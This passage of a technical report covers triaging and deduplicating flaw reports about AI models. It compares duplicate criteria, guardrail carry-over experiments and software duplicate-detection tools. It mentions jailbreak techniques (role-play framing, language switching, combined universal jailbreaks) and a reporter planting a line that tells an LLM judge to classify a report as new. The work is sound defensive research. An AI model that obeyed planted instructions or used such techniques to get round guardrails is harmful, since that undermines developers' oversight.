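| Two reports are duplicates if they share | Reports grouped together | Reports left separate | Decision it suits |
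|---|---|---|---|
| the text of the prompt | R1, R4 | R2, R3, R5 | rejecting repeat submissions |
| the technique | R1, R2, R4 | R3, R5 | paying a bounty, warning other developers |
| the harmful result | R1, R3, R4 | R2, R5 | counting incidents |
| the safeguard defeated | R1, R2, R3 | R4, R5 | deciding where to look for a fix |
| the mitigation (here, a classifier for the role-play framing) | R1, R2, if it works in Portuguese | R3, R4, R5 | planning the fix |

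No two criteria give the same groups.

A bounty programme needs a rule for duplicates that reporters can apply before any fix exists. Matching reports by their text is too narrow, because it rewards mass-produced variants like those that participants submitted at DEF CON for $50 each. Matching them by harmful result is too broad, because R3's reporter would earn nothing for a method that has little to do with R1's. Matching them by technique works better, although people can combine techniques. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Ten techniques make 45 pairs, and few companies would want to pay for 45 discoveries. They could pay for a combination only if it works clearly better than each of its techniques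 alone.

Other developers also need to know the technique, because the first developer's safeguards don't protect their models. It is less clear whether R1 and R4 are one flaw or two. The two companies' models do not share weights, so the CVE rule for shared code would separate them. The CVE rule for flawed specifications may be a better analogy. If nobody can implement a specification securely, the specification has one vulnerability, but if a secure implementation is possible, each insecure product has its own. A third company's model that resisted the framing would therefore be a reason to count R1 and R4 separately. R1's developer also cannot assume that its fix would help the other company, because nobody has systematically studied whether defences transfer between models, according to *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026).

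Incidents with the same result may still be counted separately. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, files several news reports of one event under a single incident. It calls a further incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Suppose two lawyers each rely on citations that the assistant in R5 invented, and both lose their cases. Two news stories about the first lawyer are two reports of one incident, while the second lawyer's loss is a variant. A bug tracker would close the second incident as a duplicate because one fix would prevent both, but the database records it because a second client suffered harm.

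The safeguard criterion comes closest to the software idea of a shared fault. For example, any reports of jailbreaks that succeeded at DEF CON because of the wrongly connected filter were duplicates in the full software sense, since one configuration change would have closed them all, however different their prompts. But an outsider can rarely see which safeguard failed.

### Testing whether one mitigation closes both reports

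The mitigation criterion is the direct equivalent of independent fixability, which the CVE programme adopted partly because it was quicker to apply than vulnerability type. For models, the mitigation criterion is slower to apply than technique, because a triager can read the technique from a report but needs an experiment to find out what a fix would do.

The experiment is to build a mitigation from report A alone and measure how far it lowers the failure rate of report B. If $p_B$ is B's failure rate, the carry-over from A to B is

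$$c_{A \to B} = 1 - \frac{p_B \text{ after the mitigation}}{p_B \text{ before it}}$$

A value of 1 means A's mitigation closes B completely, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it makes B worse.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, although its aim was to test how quickly a developer could block new jailbreaks. The researchers gave their defences as few as one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per technique, each aimed at a different harmful request, and the researchers trained an input classifier on them. They adjusted the classifier so that it refused as often as before. When the same techniques were used with new requests, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on average, a carry-over of 99.6%. On variants that the classifier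 had not seen, such as a different cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15, or 93.6%.

This supports treating R1 and R2 as duplicates even though they involve different requests. R2's change to Portuguese makes it more like one of the unseen variants, so the lower figure is the safer one to use. But the classifier learned from all six techniques at once, so the experiment cannot show whether an example of one technique helps against another. A triager would need to know that to compare R1 with R3.

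A system now in commercial use provides better evidence on this. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security company Sangfor updated a small guardrail model between April and June 2026. They followed it through six rounds, each of which added training data for one new threat, and tested every version on all six threats. Their measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls both when the guardrail misses an attack and when it blocks a harmless request. The differences between successive versions show how far each round helped against threats that the guardrail had not yet trained on:

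| Threat added in the round | Change in F1 on that threat | Change in F1 on threats not yet added |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | +24 | −1 to +10 |
| Misinformation about territory | +74 | −3 to +5 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | +29 | +2 to +5 |
| Help with gambling | +39 | 0 to +2 |
| Role-play framing | +11 | +2 |
| Requests disguised as mathematical symbols | +28 | none left |

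The researchers also tested the guardrail on published attacks from outside Sangfor that used the same three jailbreak techniques. F1 on these attacks rose by 9 to 19 points in the matching rounds. Technique therefore seems a reasonable substitute for the mitigation criterion when there is no time for an experiment. The evidence comes from one guardrail trained in one order, so a difference of a few points may be noise.

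A change in F1 also doesn't show which kind of error changed. The original guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the role-play round, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms, so this round would have done almost nothing for a report like R1. A triager has to measure the failure rate itself and check separately that the mitigation doesn't block more harmless requests.

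That check matters because a guardrail that blocks everything would make every jailbreak report a duplicate of every other. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a small guardrail separately for each of ten attack types, one prompt at a time. The guardrail reached its best result after a median of two updates. When they retrained all of its weights instead of a small subset, it blocked every jailbreak in the test. On a set of 640 harmful and 314 harmless ordinary prompts, this fully retrained version had an F1 score of 80. A guardrail that blocked all 954 would score about the same, if F1 treats harmful prompts as the class to detect. The version with only a small subset of weights retrained scored 85. Yang and colleagues tested each update only on the attack type it came from, so their results don't show whether an update for one type helps block others.

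Two systems from 2026 adapt continuously to new attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system detects 93.9% of attacks across more than ten kinds of jailbreak, and the guardrail in *DARWIN* (2026) catches 95.0% of unsafe prompts on average across nine benchmarks. These results are useful to a developer who wants protection, but an average over many attacks doesn't show which training examples closed which report.

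Whether two reports are duplicates also depends on the kind of mitigation and the effort put into it. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, automatically written text filters worked well against the original techniques but much less well against variants. The classifier trained without imitations left an average attack success rate of 12%, compared with about 1.3% when trained with the full set. Two reports could therefore count as separate under a weaker mitigation and as duplicates under a better one, so the triager should record which mitigation the test used.

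The test needs more runs when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that R2's failure rate has halved from 30% to 15%, a triager needs about 120 runs before the mitigation and 120 after. For R3, detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900 runs each time. Building the mitigation also takes time. One of Sangfor's rounds takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Few triagers could do this for every pair of reports, but whenever the developer builds a fix anyway, triagers can rerun all the open reports against it and note which ones it closes.

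### Partial effects, one-way duplicates and chains

A mitigation for a model may make a failure rarer without removing it, whereas a software repair normally either removes the failure or doesn't. If a classifier trained on R1 lowers R2's failure rate from 30% to 15%, an attacker who tries ten times still has an 80% chance of success, compared with 97% before. Even a reduction to 2% leaves an 18% chance. R2 should stay open in both cases. But if users meet a flaw by accident, halving its failure rate roughly halves the harm.

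These calculations assume that the mitigation lowers the chance of success equally on every attempt. But an input classifier usually gives the same result for the same prompt, so it is more likely to block some wordings completely and miss others. An attacker can reuse any wording that gets through, which is why the triager should look at the result for each wording as well as the average.

The CVE Program lets assigners choose whether the weakness left by an incomplete fix gets a new identifier. It also advises them not to count a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. Many jailbreaks that get past a classifier would receive no identifier under this guidance. For R2, the simplest solution is to keep the report under R1 and record the new failure rate.

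Carry-over can also work in only one direction. Suppose report A shows that a role-play framing works in ten forbidden categories, while report B shows it for only one of them. A classifier trained on A's examples would probably close B. One trained on B's examples might learn to look for that one category and leave the other nine open. B is then a duplicate of A, but not the reverse. The master report should be the one whose mitigation covers more, even if it arrived later. Software developers sometimes disregard the order of arrival too. Bettenburg and colleagues found that about 31% of Eclipse's master reports were newer than one of their duplicates. None of the jailbreak experiments measured carry-over in both directions for the same pair, so nobody knows how common one-way duplicates are.

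Bug trackers also contain chains, in which A is a duplicate of B and B is a duplicate of C. Chains affected 1,880 of the 27,838 duplicate links in Eclipse, and the longest had five links. Bettenburg and colleagues treated the last report in each chain as the master of all the others, which is safe if one fault causes all of them.

With model flaws, the first and last reports in a chain may have nothing in common. For example, a seventh report, R7, might describe a plain Portuguese request that gets advice in category Y. A fix for R1 might close R2 because they share a framing, and a fix for R2 might close R7 because they share a language and a category. But the fix for R1 could still leave R7 open. A triager should therefore compare each report directly with the master report. Algorithms that group many reports at once, covered in a later section, have the same problem.

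Retraining causes the opposite problem. If the next version of the model resists R1's framing and also stops inventing citations, one change has closed both R1 and R5, yet no triager would call them duplicates. The CVE rule covers this case with the word "independently". Bugs are separate if a developer could have fixed each one alone, even if rewriting the whole program removes them all. For a model, the triager should use the narrowest mitigation that closes A. It also helps to build a second mitigation the same way from an unrelated report. If the second mitigation lowers B's failure rate just as much, the effect comes from retraining in general, not from anything A and B share.

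Such side effects reached several other threats in Sangfor's role-play round, when the company added a stage of reinforcement learning that drew on all the data from earlier rounds. Ming and colleagues report that this stage raised F1 on role-play and on all four threats from those earlier rounds. F1 fell by 4.5 points on requests disguised as mathematical symbols, which the guardrail had not yet been trained on.

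### What a duplicate report is worth

Triagers should keep R2's details when they file it under R1. Many software projects close a duplicate and ignore its details. Bettenburg and colleagues measured what this loses by comparing 16,511 master reports in Eclipse with their duplicates. Merging the duplicates into the master reports raised the average number of operating systems listed per problem from 1 to 1.63. The average number of distinct crash traces per problem, judged by the error and the five most recent function calls, rose from 0.24 to 0.53.

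The researchers also trained a program to predict which developer would fix a bug. The right developer was among its first five suggestions 56% of the time when the training data included duplicates, and 51% when it did not. They did not measure whether developers used the extra details or fixed bugs faster because of them, and they acknowledge that more information can also distract.

The argument for keeping duplicates is probably stronger for flaws that appear only some of the time. A second report of the 2002 browser crash from an identical computer would have added almost nothing, whereas a second person who tries R3's prompt 20 times doubles the evidence about its failure rate. Reports with different wording are even more useful. R1 shows that the framing worked once, in one category. R2 shows that it also works in another language and category, so a mitigation that covers only English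 or only category X would be too narrow.

A developer can also produce near-duplicates itself, as Peng and colleagues did with their imitations. Once it has a good example and a model that can write a thousand more, another report with similar wording adds little. Reports are most valuable where the model's imitations are poor. Sangfor's system closed 14 of 15 new threats in its first two months. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that wrote the training data were weak in such languages. Someone who speaks the language could have supplied better examples. The system also needs at least 30 examples of a new technique before it starts a round, and a triager who discards duplicates might not have enough.

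Exact copies add much less information. Eclipse had 521 duplicates that users probably submitted by accident, and one tester filed 40 reports of a single problem within a minute. Fifty copies of a jailbreak from social media show that it is spreading, which may be a reason to fix it sooner, but they don't show where else it works. To find the limits of a flaw, the triager also needs the prompts that did not work. The triager can ask each new reporter for these when adding the report to the master report.

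## Finding duplicates from the text of reports

Triagers can't remember every report in a large tracker, so most software tools for finding duplicates work like search engines. The tool uses the new report as a query and returns a ranked list of older reports for the triager to check. It ranks them by how similar they look to the new report, but similarity is only a clue that one fix would close both.

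The usual measure of success is recall at $k$. If a test contains $m$ reports that are known duplicates, and the right master report is among the first $k$ suggestions for $n_k$ of them, then

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{n_k}{m}$$

Suppose a tool ranks possible master reports for each of four duplicates. The right one appears second for one duplicate, fourth for another and eighth for a third, and is missing from the list for the last. Recall at 5 is then 50%, and recall at 10 is 75%. Researchers rarely consider more than ten suggestions because developers rarely look at more than that. If a master report already has duplicates filed under it, the tool compares the new report with every report in the group and keeps the highest score.

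Recall at $k$ is measured only on duplicate reports, but in most projects the great majority of reports are not duplicates. A tool with perfect recall at 10 would still show ten wrong suggestions for each report that is not a duplicate.

### Counting shared words

The simplest tools turn each report into a list of word weights. First they remove common words such as "the" and reduce related forms such as "crashes" and "crashing" to one stem. A standard weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the report by $\log(N/N_t)$, where $N$ is the number of reports in the tracker and $N_t$ is the number that contain the word. In a tracker of 1,000 reports, a word found in 500 of them gets a factor of 0.7, and a word found in five gets 5.3. The tool then compares two reports' lists of weights, $a$ and $b$, by their cosine similarity:

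$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

This is 0 if the reports share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

In *Detection of duplicate defect reports using natural language processing*, Runeson, Alexandersson and Nyholm (2007) tried word-based matching on reports at the phone maker Sony Ericsson. Their prototype found about 40% of the duplicates in one large project, and they argued that the approach could find about two thirds. Changing the similarity measure made little difference, but counting title words twice helped slightly. They estimated that the tool would save about 20 hours of triage per 1,000 reports.

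In *A Replicated Study on Duplicate Detection*, Borg, Runeson and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with the free search engine Lucene on 20,175 Android reports. Results were best when the title had about three times the weight of the description, but this raised recall by only 3%. Recall at 10 was just 13.8%, largely because they required the tool to find every other report of the same problem rather than one master report. In their data, 160 reports had at least 20 duplicates each, more than a list of ten can hold.

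Limiting the search to recent reports helped at Sony Ericsson, where most duplicates arrived within three months of the master report. It did not help on the Android data, and *Revisiting the Performance Evaluation of Automated Approaches* (2017) also found no significant gain. Filtering older reports by their resolution worked better. A report of a bug that developers fixed long ago is unlikely to be the master of one filed today, and this filtering improved two search tools by a median of 7% to 21.5%.

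### REP and a worked example

One of those two tools was REP, which Sun, Lo and colleagues introduced in *Towards More Accurate Retrieval of Duplicate Bug Reports* in 2011. REP combines the text of a report with the fields that the reporter fills in. Its score for an old report $d$ and a new report $q$ is a weighted sum of seven features:

$$\text{REP}(d,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i \cdot \text{feature}_i(d,q)$$

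| Feature | Value | Example of a tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | text score | 1.163 |
| Shared two-word phrases | text score | 0.013 |
| Product | 1 if the same, otherwise 0 | 2.285 |
| Component | 1 if the same, otherwise 0 | 0.032 |
| Type (defect, task or feature request) | 1 if the same, otherwise 0 | 0.772 |
| Priority | 1 / (1 + difference) | 0.381 |
| Version | 1 / (1 + difference) | 2.427 |

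The text score extends a search-engine formula called BM25F. In its basic form it adds up, over every word $t$ that the two reports share,

$$\log\frac{N}{N_t} \cdot \frac{TF(d,t)}{k_1 + TF(d,t)}$$

Here $TF(d,t)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the old report, weighted by field (summary or description) and corrected for the field's length. The second fraction never exceeds 1, so a word that occurs twenty times counts only slightly more than one that occurs a few times. Sun and colleagues added a factor for the word's prominence in the new report, because search queries are short while a bug report can exceed a hundred words.

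REP has 19 adjustable numbers. A program tunes them on triples of past reports, each containing a report, a duplicate of it and an unrelated report. It gradually changes the numbers so that the duplicate scores higher than the unrelated report.

To see how this works on model flaws, suppose that R2 has just arrived at a tracker of 1,000 reports that already holds R1 and R3. The summaries read:

- R1: "Role-play framing: advice in category X"
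- R2: "Role-play framing in Portuguese: advice in category Y"
- R3: "Homework request: advice in category X"

Suppose also that "role-play" occurs in 50 of the 1,000 reports, "framing" in 100, "advice" in 200 and "category" in 500. For brevity, the example uses only the summaries, treats them as equally long and leaves out the factor for the new report. With a summary weight of 3 and $k_1 = 2$, which are close to the tuned values, the second fraction is 3/(2+3) = 0.6 for every shared word. R1 shares all four words with R2 and gets a text score of 0.6 × (3.00 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.69) = 4.56. R3 shares only "advice" and "category" and gets 1.38.

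R1's reporter sent a single screenshot and left the product and version blank, while R2 and R3 name the same product and version. If a blank field counts as a mismatch, the weighted scores are:

| | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Product | 0 | 2.3 |
| Version | 0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 5.3 | 6.3 |

The table omits the type and priority, on which R1 and R3 would score alike, and the two features with weights close to zero. R3 scores higher than R1, even though R1 describes the same technique as R2. Any other report that has the right product and version and mentions "advice" would also outrank R1, so R1 could easily drop out of the first ten. R1 would have scored 10.0 if its reporter had filled in the product and version.

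### Neural encoders and the 2022 benchmark

Comparing reports by word counts misses the similarity between "disappeared" and "was lost". Neural networks can learn that these expressions mean nearly the same thing, and researchers began training such networks to compare bug reports.

Siamese Pair uses two identical copies of a network, each of which turns one report into a vector, a list of numbers. The network has separate parts for the summary, the description and the fields. Training pushes the vectors of duplicates closer together than those of unrelated reports by at least a set margin. The tool then ranks old reports by their cosine similarity to the new one. SABD compares each word in one report with all the words in the other before compressing either text, and then estimates the probability that the reports are duplicates. This preserves detail that a single vector may lose, but the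 network has to process every pair separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these newer tools were really better in their 2022 benchmark. They suspected that earlier comparisons were misleading in three ways:

- **Age.** Most studies used reports from 1998 to 2014. On Eclipse and Mozilla data, results for 2012–2014 differed significantly from those for 2018–2020 in five of six combinations of tool and project.
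- **State.** Studies used each report's fields as they stood when researchers collected the data, not as the reporter first filled them in. This made no significant difference, although about a quarter of Mozilla's reports had changed component.
- **Tracker.** Studies used Bugzilla almost exclusively. Results on Jira and GitHub differed significantly from those on Bugzilla in all but one comparison.

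The benchmark therefore uses three trackers' reports from 2018 to 2020. Each tool was trained on the first two years and tested on finding duplicates in the third, searching one year of older reports.

| Project (tracker) | Reports | Share that are duplicates | Better of REP and SABD, recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse (Bugzilla) | 27,583 | 5.2% | REP |
| Mozilla (Bugzilla) | 193,587 | 10.4% | about equal |
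| Hadoop (Jira) | 14,016 | 2.7% | REP |
| Spark (Jira) | 9,579 | 3.7% | REP |
| Kibana (GitHub) | 17,016 | 2.8% | REP |
| VSCode (GitHub) | 62,092 | 7.0% | SABD, by 9% |

REP was a decade old, but across the six projects its recall at 10 was on average 22.3% higher than that of SABD, the strongest of four deep-learning tools. SABD did well only on the two projects with the most duplicates to learn from. Spark had 414 duplicate pairs for training, while VSCode had 9,008. The best tool for each project put the right master report in the first five places for only 40% to 60% of duplicates.

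Zhang and colleagues also blanked one field at a time to see how much each affected REP's results. On Eclipse, recall at 10 fell from 72% to 57% without the description and to 61% without the summary. Blanking the product, component or priority lowered it by no more than three points.

The comparison also included two tools already in use. Bugzilla's search, which Mozilla uses, looks through old reports for the words in a new report's summary. It beat two of the deep-learning tools on every project, but REP's recall at 10 was 22% to 63% higher. VSCodeBot, a Microsoft program, posts up to five possible duplicates under a new VSCode issue. REP and SABD beat its recall at 5 by 8% to 10%, even though the test favoured the bot by including only issues on which it had made suggestions.

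Mozilla's search runs while the user is still filling in the form, so it can prevent a duplicate, but it has to be fast because a delay of more than a second interrupts people's train of thought. On Mozilla's data, REP needed 0.25 seconds per report, while SABD needed 12.6. VSCodeBot runs after submission, so it could use a slower and more accurate method, even one that runs overnight.

The researchers read 50 of the duplicates that REP, SABD and Siamese Pair had all missed. Some descriptions were too short, or the evidence was in a screenshot, which the tools could not process. In one VSCode pair, one reporter wrote that something "overlaps" and the other that the program "loads them twice", but their screenshots showed the same bug. Other descriptions mixed prose with code and logs, which the tools treated as ordinary text. The hardest pairs described different failures with the same cause,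 and even experienced developers might not recognise them as duplicates.

### Language models as readers and judges

Asking a language model to compare a new report with every old one is slow and expensive in a large tracker. *CUPID* (Zhang, Irsan and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-3.5 to prepare reports for REP. If a description contained a web address or the dotted names typical of code and error logs, GPT-3.5 picked out keywords to replace the original text. REP then searched as usual.

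| Recall at 10 | Spark | Hadoop | Kibana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese Pair | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| SABD | 33% | 41% | 56% |
| REP | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| CUPID | 60% | 64% | 65% |

CUPID's gain over REP was consistent but small. Of the 357 test duplicates across the three projects, CUPID found about 13 more than REP did. One was a Hadoop report containing only the output of a failed build. REP matched it to another report full of error messages, while CUPID's keywords matched it to the right one. But extracting keywords can also discard the best evidence. REP matched two Spark reports by their similar test output, which the keywords left out.

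Embeddings address the wording problem more directly. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, much as Siamese Pair does, but it has already learned from a lot of general text and needs no training on the tracker's reports. *GitBugs* (Patil, Tao and Jadon, 2025) embedded only the reports' summaries and reached a recall at 10 of 61% on 300 queries. This is close to REP's results, although the data differ.

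Newer systems use a quick search to pick candidates and then have a language model compare each candidate with the new report. Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026), in *TianoForge*, built one for a firmware project. It ranks old reports twice, by embeddings and by shared words, and gives each one the score

$$\frac{1}{60 + \text{embedding rank}} + \frac{1}{60 + \text{word rank}}$$

An old report ranked first by embeddings but 40th by words scores 0.026, less than one ranked fifth by both (0.031). The combined score therefore favours reports on which the two methods agree. The top five reports go to a language model, which should answer "duplicate" only if the root cause and the component are the same.

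Siavash and colleagues tested ten models on 75 reports that included only two duplicate pairs. Nearly every model found one of the two on average, so the test could not show which was best at finding duplicates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o mini raised no false alarms, while GPT-4o wrongly flagged roughly 17 of the 75 reports when it was also shown past duplicates as examples. These examples increased false alarms for most models. The researchers identified the two pairs by checking what the models had flagged, so the results leave out any duplicate that every model missed.

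*PROBE* (2026) tests the search step on a larger scale, using bugs that coding agents found in 20 software repositories. Its filter sends a pair of findings to a language model if any of six similarity signals passes a low threshold. On new data, the filter let through 472 of 474 duplicate pairs. One of the signals is whether two findings point to overlapping lines of code, which can't be used for model flaws because they have no line numbers.

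*Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) points out that a language model cannot recognise a duplicate that the search never retrieved. If the search finds 60% of master reports in its first ten results, even a perfect judge that reads only those ten can find no more than 60%. Letting it read 50 or 100 candidates raises this limit but costs more.

### Ranked lists and thresholds

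A ranked list always contains suggested duplicates, even for a report of something new. A tool that automatically filters the queue or merges reports must also be able to return "no duplicate". One way is to count two reports as duplicates only if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

*Automated Duplicate Bug Report Detection in Large Open Bug Repositories* (Laney, Barovic and Moin, 2025) favours this approach. The researchers embedded old Eclipse reports, sorted them by topic and tried thresholds of 85%, 90% and 95%. Accuracy rose from 70% to 79% as the threshold increased. But only 17.6% of the reports were duplicates, and the researchers counted correctly finding no duplicate as a success, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 82%. Their best accuracy was 92%, with each report first summarised by GPT-3.5, but they could afford this for only about 2,000 reports.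 When the method produced a ranked list, its recall at 10 was 18%.

They also trained classifiers to predict from a report's text whether it was a duplicate. The most accurate one classified 75% of reports correctly, but it caught only 21% of duplicates, and only 26% of the reports it flagged were duplicates.

High accuracy on balanced data can be misleading for a related reason. *Advaita* (Kumar, Madanu and colleagues, 2020) reports 87% precision and 86% recall for a Cisco tool on Firefox data, about half of which were duplicates. These figures imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, comparing a new report with 1,000 unrelated old ones would raise about 130 false alarms.

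Thresholds also depend on the embedding model and the kind of text. Most of Patil and colleagues' similarity scores for the top ten candidates were below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.85 would have rejected nearly all of them, including many real duplicates. A developer would have to choose a high threshold using its own reports, because a wrong merge can hide a separate problem. The triager can still have a ranked list of candidates that score below the threshold.

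### What changes when the reports describe a model

All of these results come from work on software, using bug reports, crash data and coding agents' findings. None of the studies measured duplicate detection on flaw reports about AI models, so their recall figures don't estimate how often a tool would lead a triager from R2 to R1. The studies do show what each method depends on, and some of those conditions are different for reports about AI models.

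The reliance on free text is encouraging, because nearly every flaw report has a description. REP also did well on Kibana, whose GitHub reports had no fields it could use. A new queue of flaw reports is likely to be too small to train a model like SABD, but REP needs less training data and ready-made embeddings need none. If the queue is as small as the one at DEF CON, which had 200 reports, a language model can compare each new report with all the others, which avoids a search step that could miss duplicates.

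The fields are less reliable. Flaw reports often lack a version, yet version had the largest weight in the example from Sun and colleagues. A tool for flaw reports should treat a blank field as unknown, not as a mismatch. "Component" has no obvious equivalent in flaw reports, and whatever field replaces it will partly determine which reports count as duplicates. Asking for the category of harm would raise R3's similarity score with R1, since both involve category X, while asking for the technique would raise R2's.

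Filtering out reports that developers closed long ago is also riskier for AI flaws than for software bugs, because if a fixed flaw returns, the triager needs the old report.

Reporters have no agreed names for techniques. R1's reporter calls the framing "role-play", but someone else might write "persona", "character" or "fiction", which word matching would miss. An early version of ChatGPT had similar trouble with software reports. Sridhara, Ranjani and Mazumdar (2023), in *ChatGPT*, gave it ten pairs of duplicate VSCode reports, and it recognised six. It matched a report that the program had disappeared after a restart with one saying it was lost on shutdown, but failed on other pairs that used different terms. Current models are far more capable, but the opposite error, matching reports that describe different techniques, may be harder to avoid. R3's reporter could truthfully write that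 the user "plays the role of a student", which sounds like R1 although the technique is different. Embeddings could make this worse, because two reports about category X share a topic even if their techniques differ.

A remedy similar to CUPID would be to have a language model rewrite every report under fixed headings, such as the framing, the request, the language and the result. The tool could then compare framings only with framings, so R1 and R2 would match on framing even though their requests and languages differ. None of these studies tested this, so a developer should first try it on pairs of reports that its own triagers have already judged.

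Separate headings would also help with long prompts. A reporter may write two sentences of description and paste in a prompt of 2,000 words. If the prompt is a story about a shipwreck, a tool that compares all the text together may match the report with others about ships. REP had the same problem with the Hadoop report full of build output. The prompt should have its own field and weight, but the tool should still use it, because two reports with the same pasted prompt are very probably duplicates, as the matching test output in Spark showed.

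Bounties that pay only for new findings give reporters a reason to disguise duplicates, which they can do by changing both the description and the prompt while keeping the technique. The software studies did not test this, and most of the reporters in them had no reason to hide a duplicate. Recall measured on ordinary reports would therefore overstate recall on disguised ones. A developer can estimate the difference by having a language model reword known reports and measuring how far recall at 10 falls.

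For the same reason, showing reporters a list of similar reports before they submit suits some flaws better than others. The list would save time for the users who filed R5 and R6, who may be glad to learn that the company already knows about the invented citations or mixed languages. For a jailbreak, it would reveal unfixed flaws that other people found and let a reporter keep rewording a draft until no match appeared. In that case, only the triager should see the list, after the report is submitted.

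A language model that reads flaw reports also encounters text written to manipulate language models. It may refuse to process a report because the contents are harmful. In a system like TianoForge, whose default answer is "not a duplicate", a carelessly written program could treat that refusal as a finding that the report is new. The program should label refusals separately and fall back to word matching or embeddings.

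The model may also follow instructions inside the report. A jailbreak prompt could cause this by accident, and a bounty hunter could add a line telling the model to classify the report as new. Limiting the model to a few permitted answers prevents any other output, but that line could still work because "new" has to be one of the answers. Word counts and embeddings cannot follow instructions, although a reporter can influence them by adding irrelevant text. If they rank an old report very high and the language model answers "new", a person should read both.

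## Grouping reports by prompts, transcripts and crash data

Software triagers can compare crash data as well as reporters' descriptions. A program can record what it was doing when it crashed, and two crashes with similar records often come from the same bug, even if people describe them very differently. For a model flaw, the closest equivalents to these records are the prompt and the transcript of the conversation.

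### Sorting crashes by their stack traces

The usual crash record is a stack trace, a list of the function calls still in progress when the program crashed, with the latest at the top. Each entry is called a frame. A deduplication tool converts the top few frames into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same text and almost always different for different texts. It then groups all crashes with the same hash as one problem.

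How crashes are grouped depends on what goes into the hash. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes a scheme with two hashes. The "major" hash uses only function names, so it tends to group dissimilar crashes. The "minor" hash is more precise because it adds line numbers and covers any number of frames, but a difference of one line gives a new hash.

*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes the largest system of this kind, Windows Error Reporting. In ten years it collected billions of error reports from about a billion machines and sorted them into groups called buckets. Microsoft uses the buckets to decide what developers should work on first and to tell users about fixes.

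A bucket can be too broad or too narrow. A developer blog by Microsoft (2020) describes a false merge, in which the system attributes unrelated failures to a general error-handling function that they pass through. The blog calls the opposite error, a false split, "bucket spray". A problem that occurs tens of thousands of times a day can end up in as many buckets, with one report in each. No bucket then reaches the count at which the system automatically files a bug, so a common problem can go unnoticed.

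*ReBucket* (2012) measures how similar two stack traces are instead of requiring identical hashes. Matches near the top of the stack count for more, because the functions there are more likely to contain the bug. On crashes from five Microsoft products, its average F-measure was about 0.88. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a group mixes different bugs or when one bug is split across groups.

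To count such errors, researchers need to know which bug caused each crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) used the patches that fixed the crashes to determine this. The crashes came from a fuzzer, a program that feeds large numbers of altered inputs to other software. A common method, which compares the parts of the code that each input reached, classed 57,142 of the crashing inputs as unique, but nine patches fixed them all. Stack hashes did better, with about 46 different hashes per bug on average, but they also gave some crashes from different bugs the same hash. In five cases, the only crash that revealed a bug shared its hash with crashes from other bugs, so deduplication would have discarded the only evidence of that bug. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) repeats the warning for hashes of three stack frames.

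### GPTrace

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hash with embeddings. For each crash, the program collects the full stack trace, a version without the functions' arguments, and a report from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. It embeds each text separately, scales the three vectors to the same length and adds them, which strengthens any feature that appears in more than one of the texts.

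It then groups the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points lying close together and labels isolated points as noise. HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. Herter and colleagues count each noise point as its own group, since some bugs cause only one crash. The program tries many distance thresholds and keeps the results with the densest and most stable groups. From these it picks the one with the fewest groups, to reduce manual work.

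The researchers tested GPTrace on 327,071 crashes of 14 programs, caused by 50 known bugs, and compared it with three other tools. The percentages are averages over the 14 programs:

| Tool | What it compares | Groups made for 50 bugs | Crashes that match their group's main bug | Crashes in their bug's largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | Embeddings of crash data | 75 | 98% | 94% |
| Crashwalk | Hashes of stack traces | 1,213 | 98% | 69% |
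| DeFault | Pieces of code linked to crashing | 28 | 82% | 97% |
| Igor | Shortened paths through the program | 40 | 78% | 83% |

Crashwalk rarely grouped crashes from different bugs together, but it split the crashes from one program's only bug into 121 groups, while GPTrace put them in one. A tool can also produce the right number of groups but put crashes in the wrong ones. For a program with six bugs, GPTrace made six groups, but about 15% of the crashes were in a group made up mainly of crashes from another bug. All 14 programs are well-known software written in C or C++, and the embedding model had probably seen text about them in training, so GPTrace may do worse on unfamiliar code.

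Herter and colleagues also describe an older method that groups crashes together if an approximate fix for one also prevents the others. This is the software version of the mitigation test of sameness. They consider the method impractical for large numbers of crashes because a person has to write the fixes and each type of bug needs a different kind of fix.

### Hashes and shared word sequences

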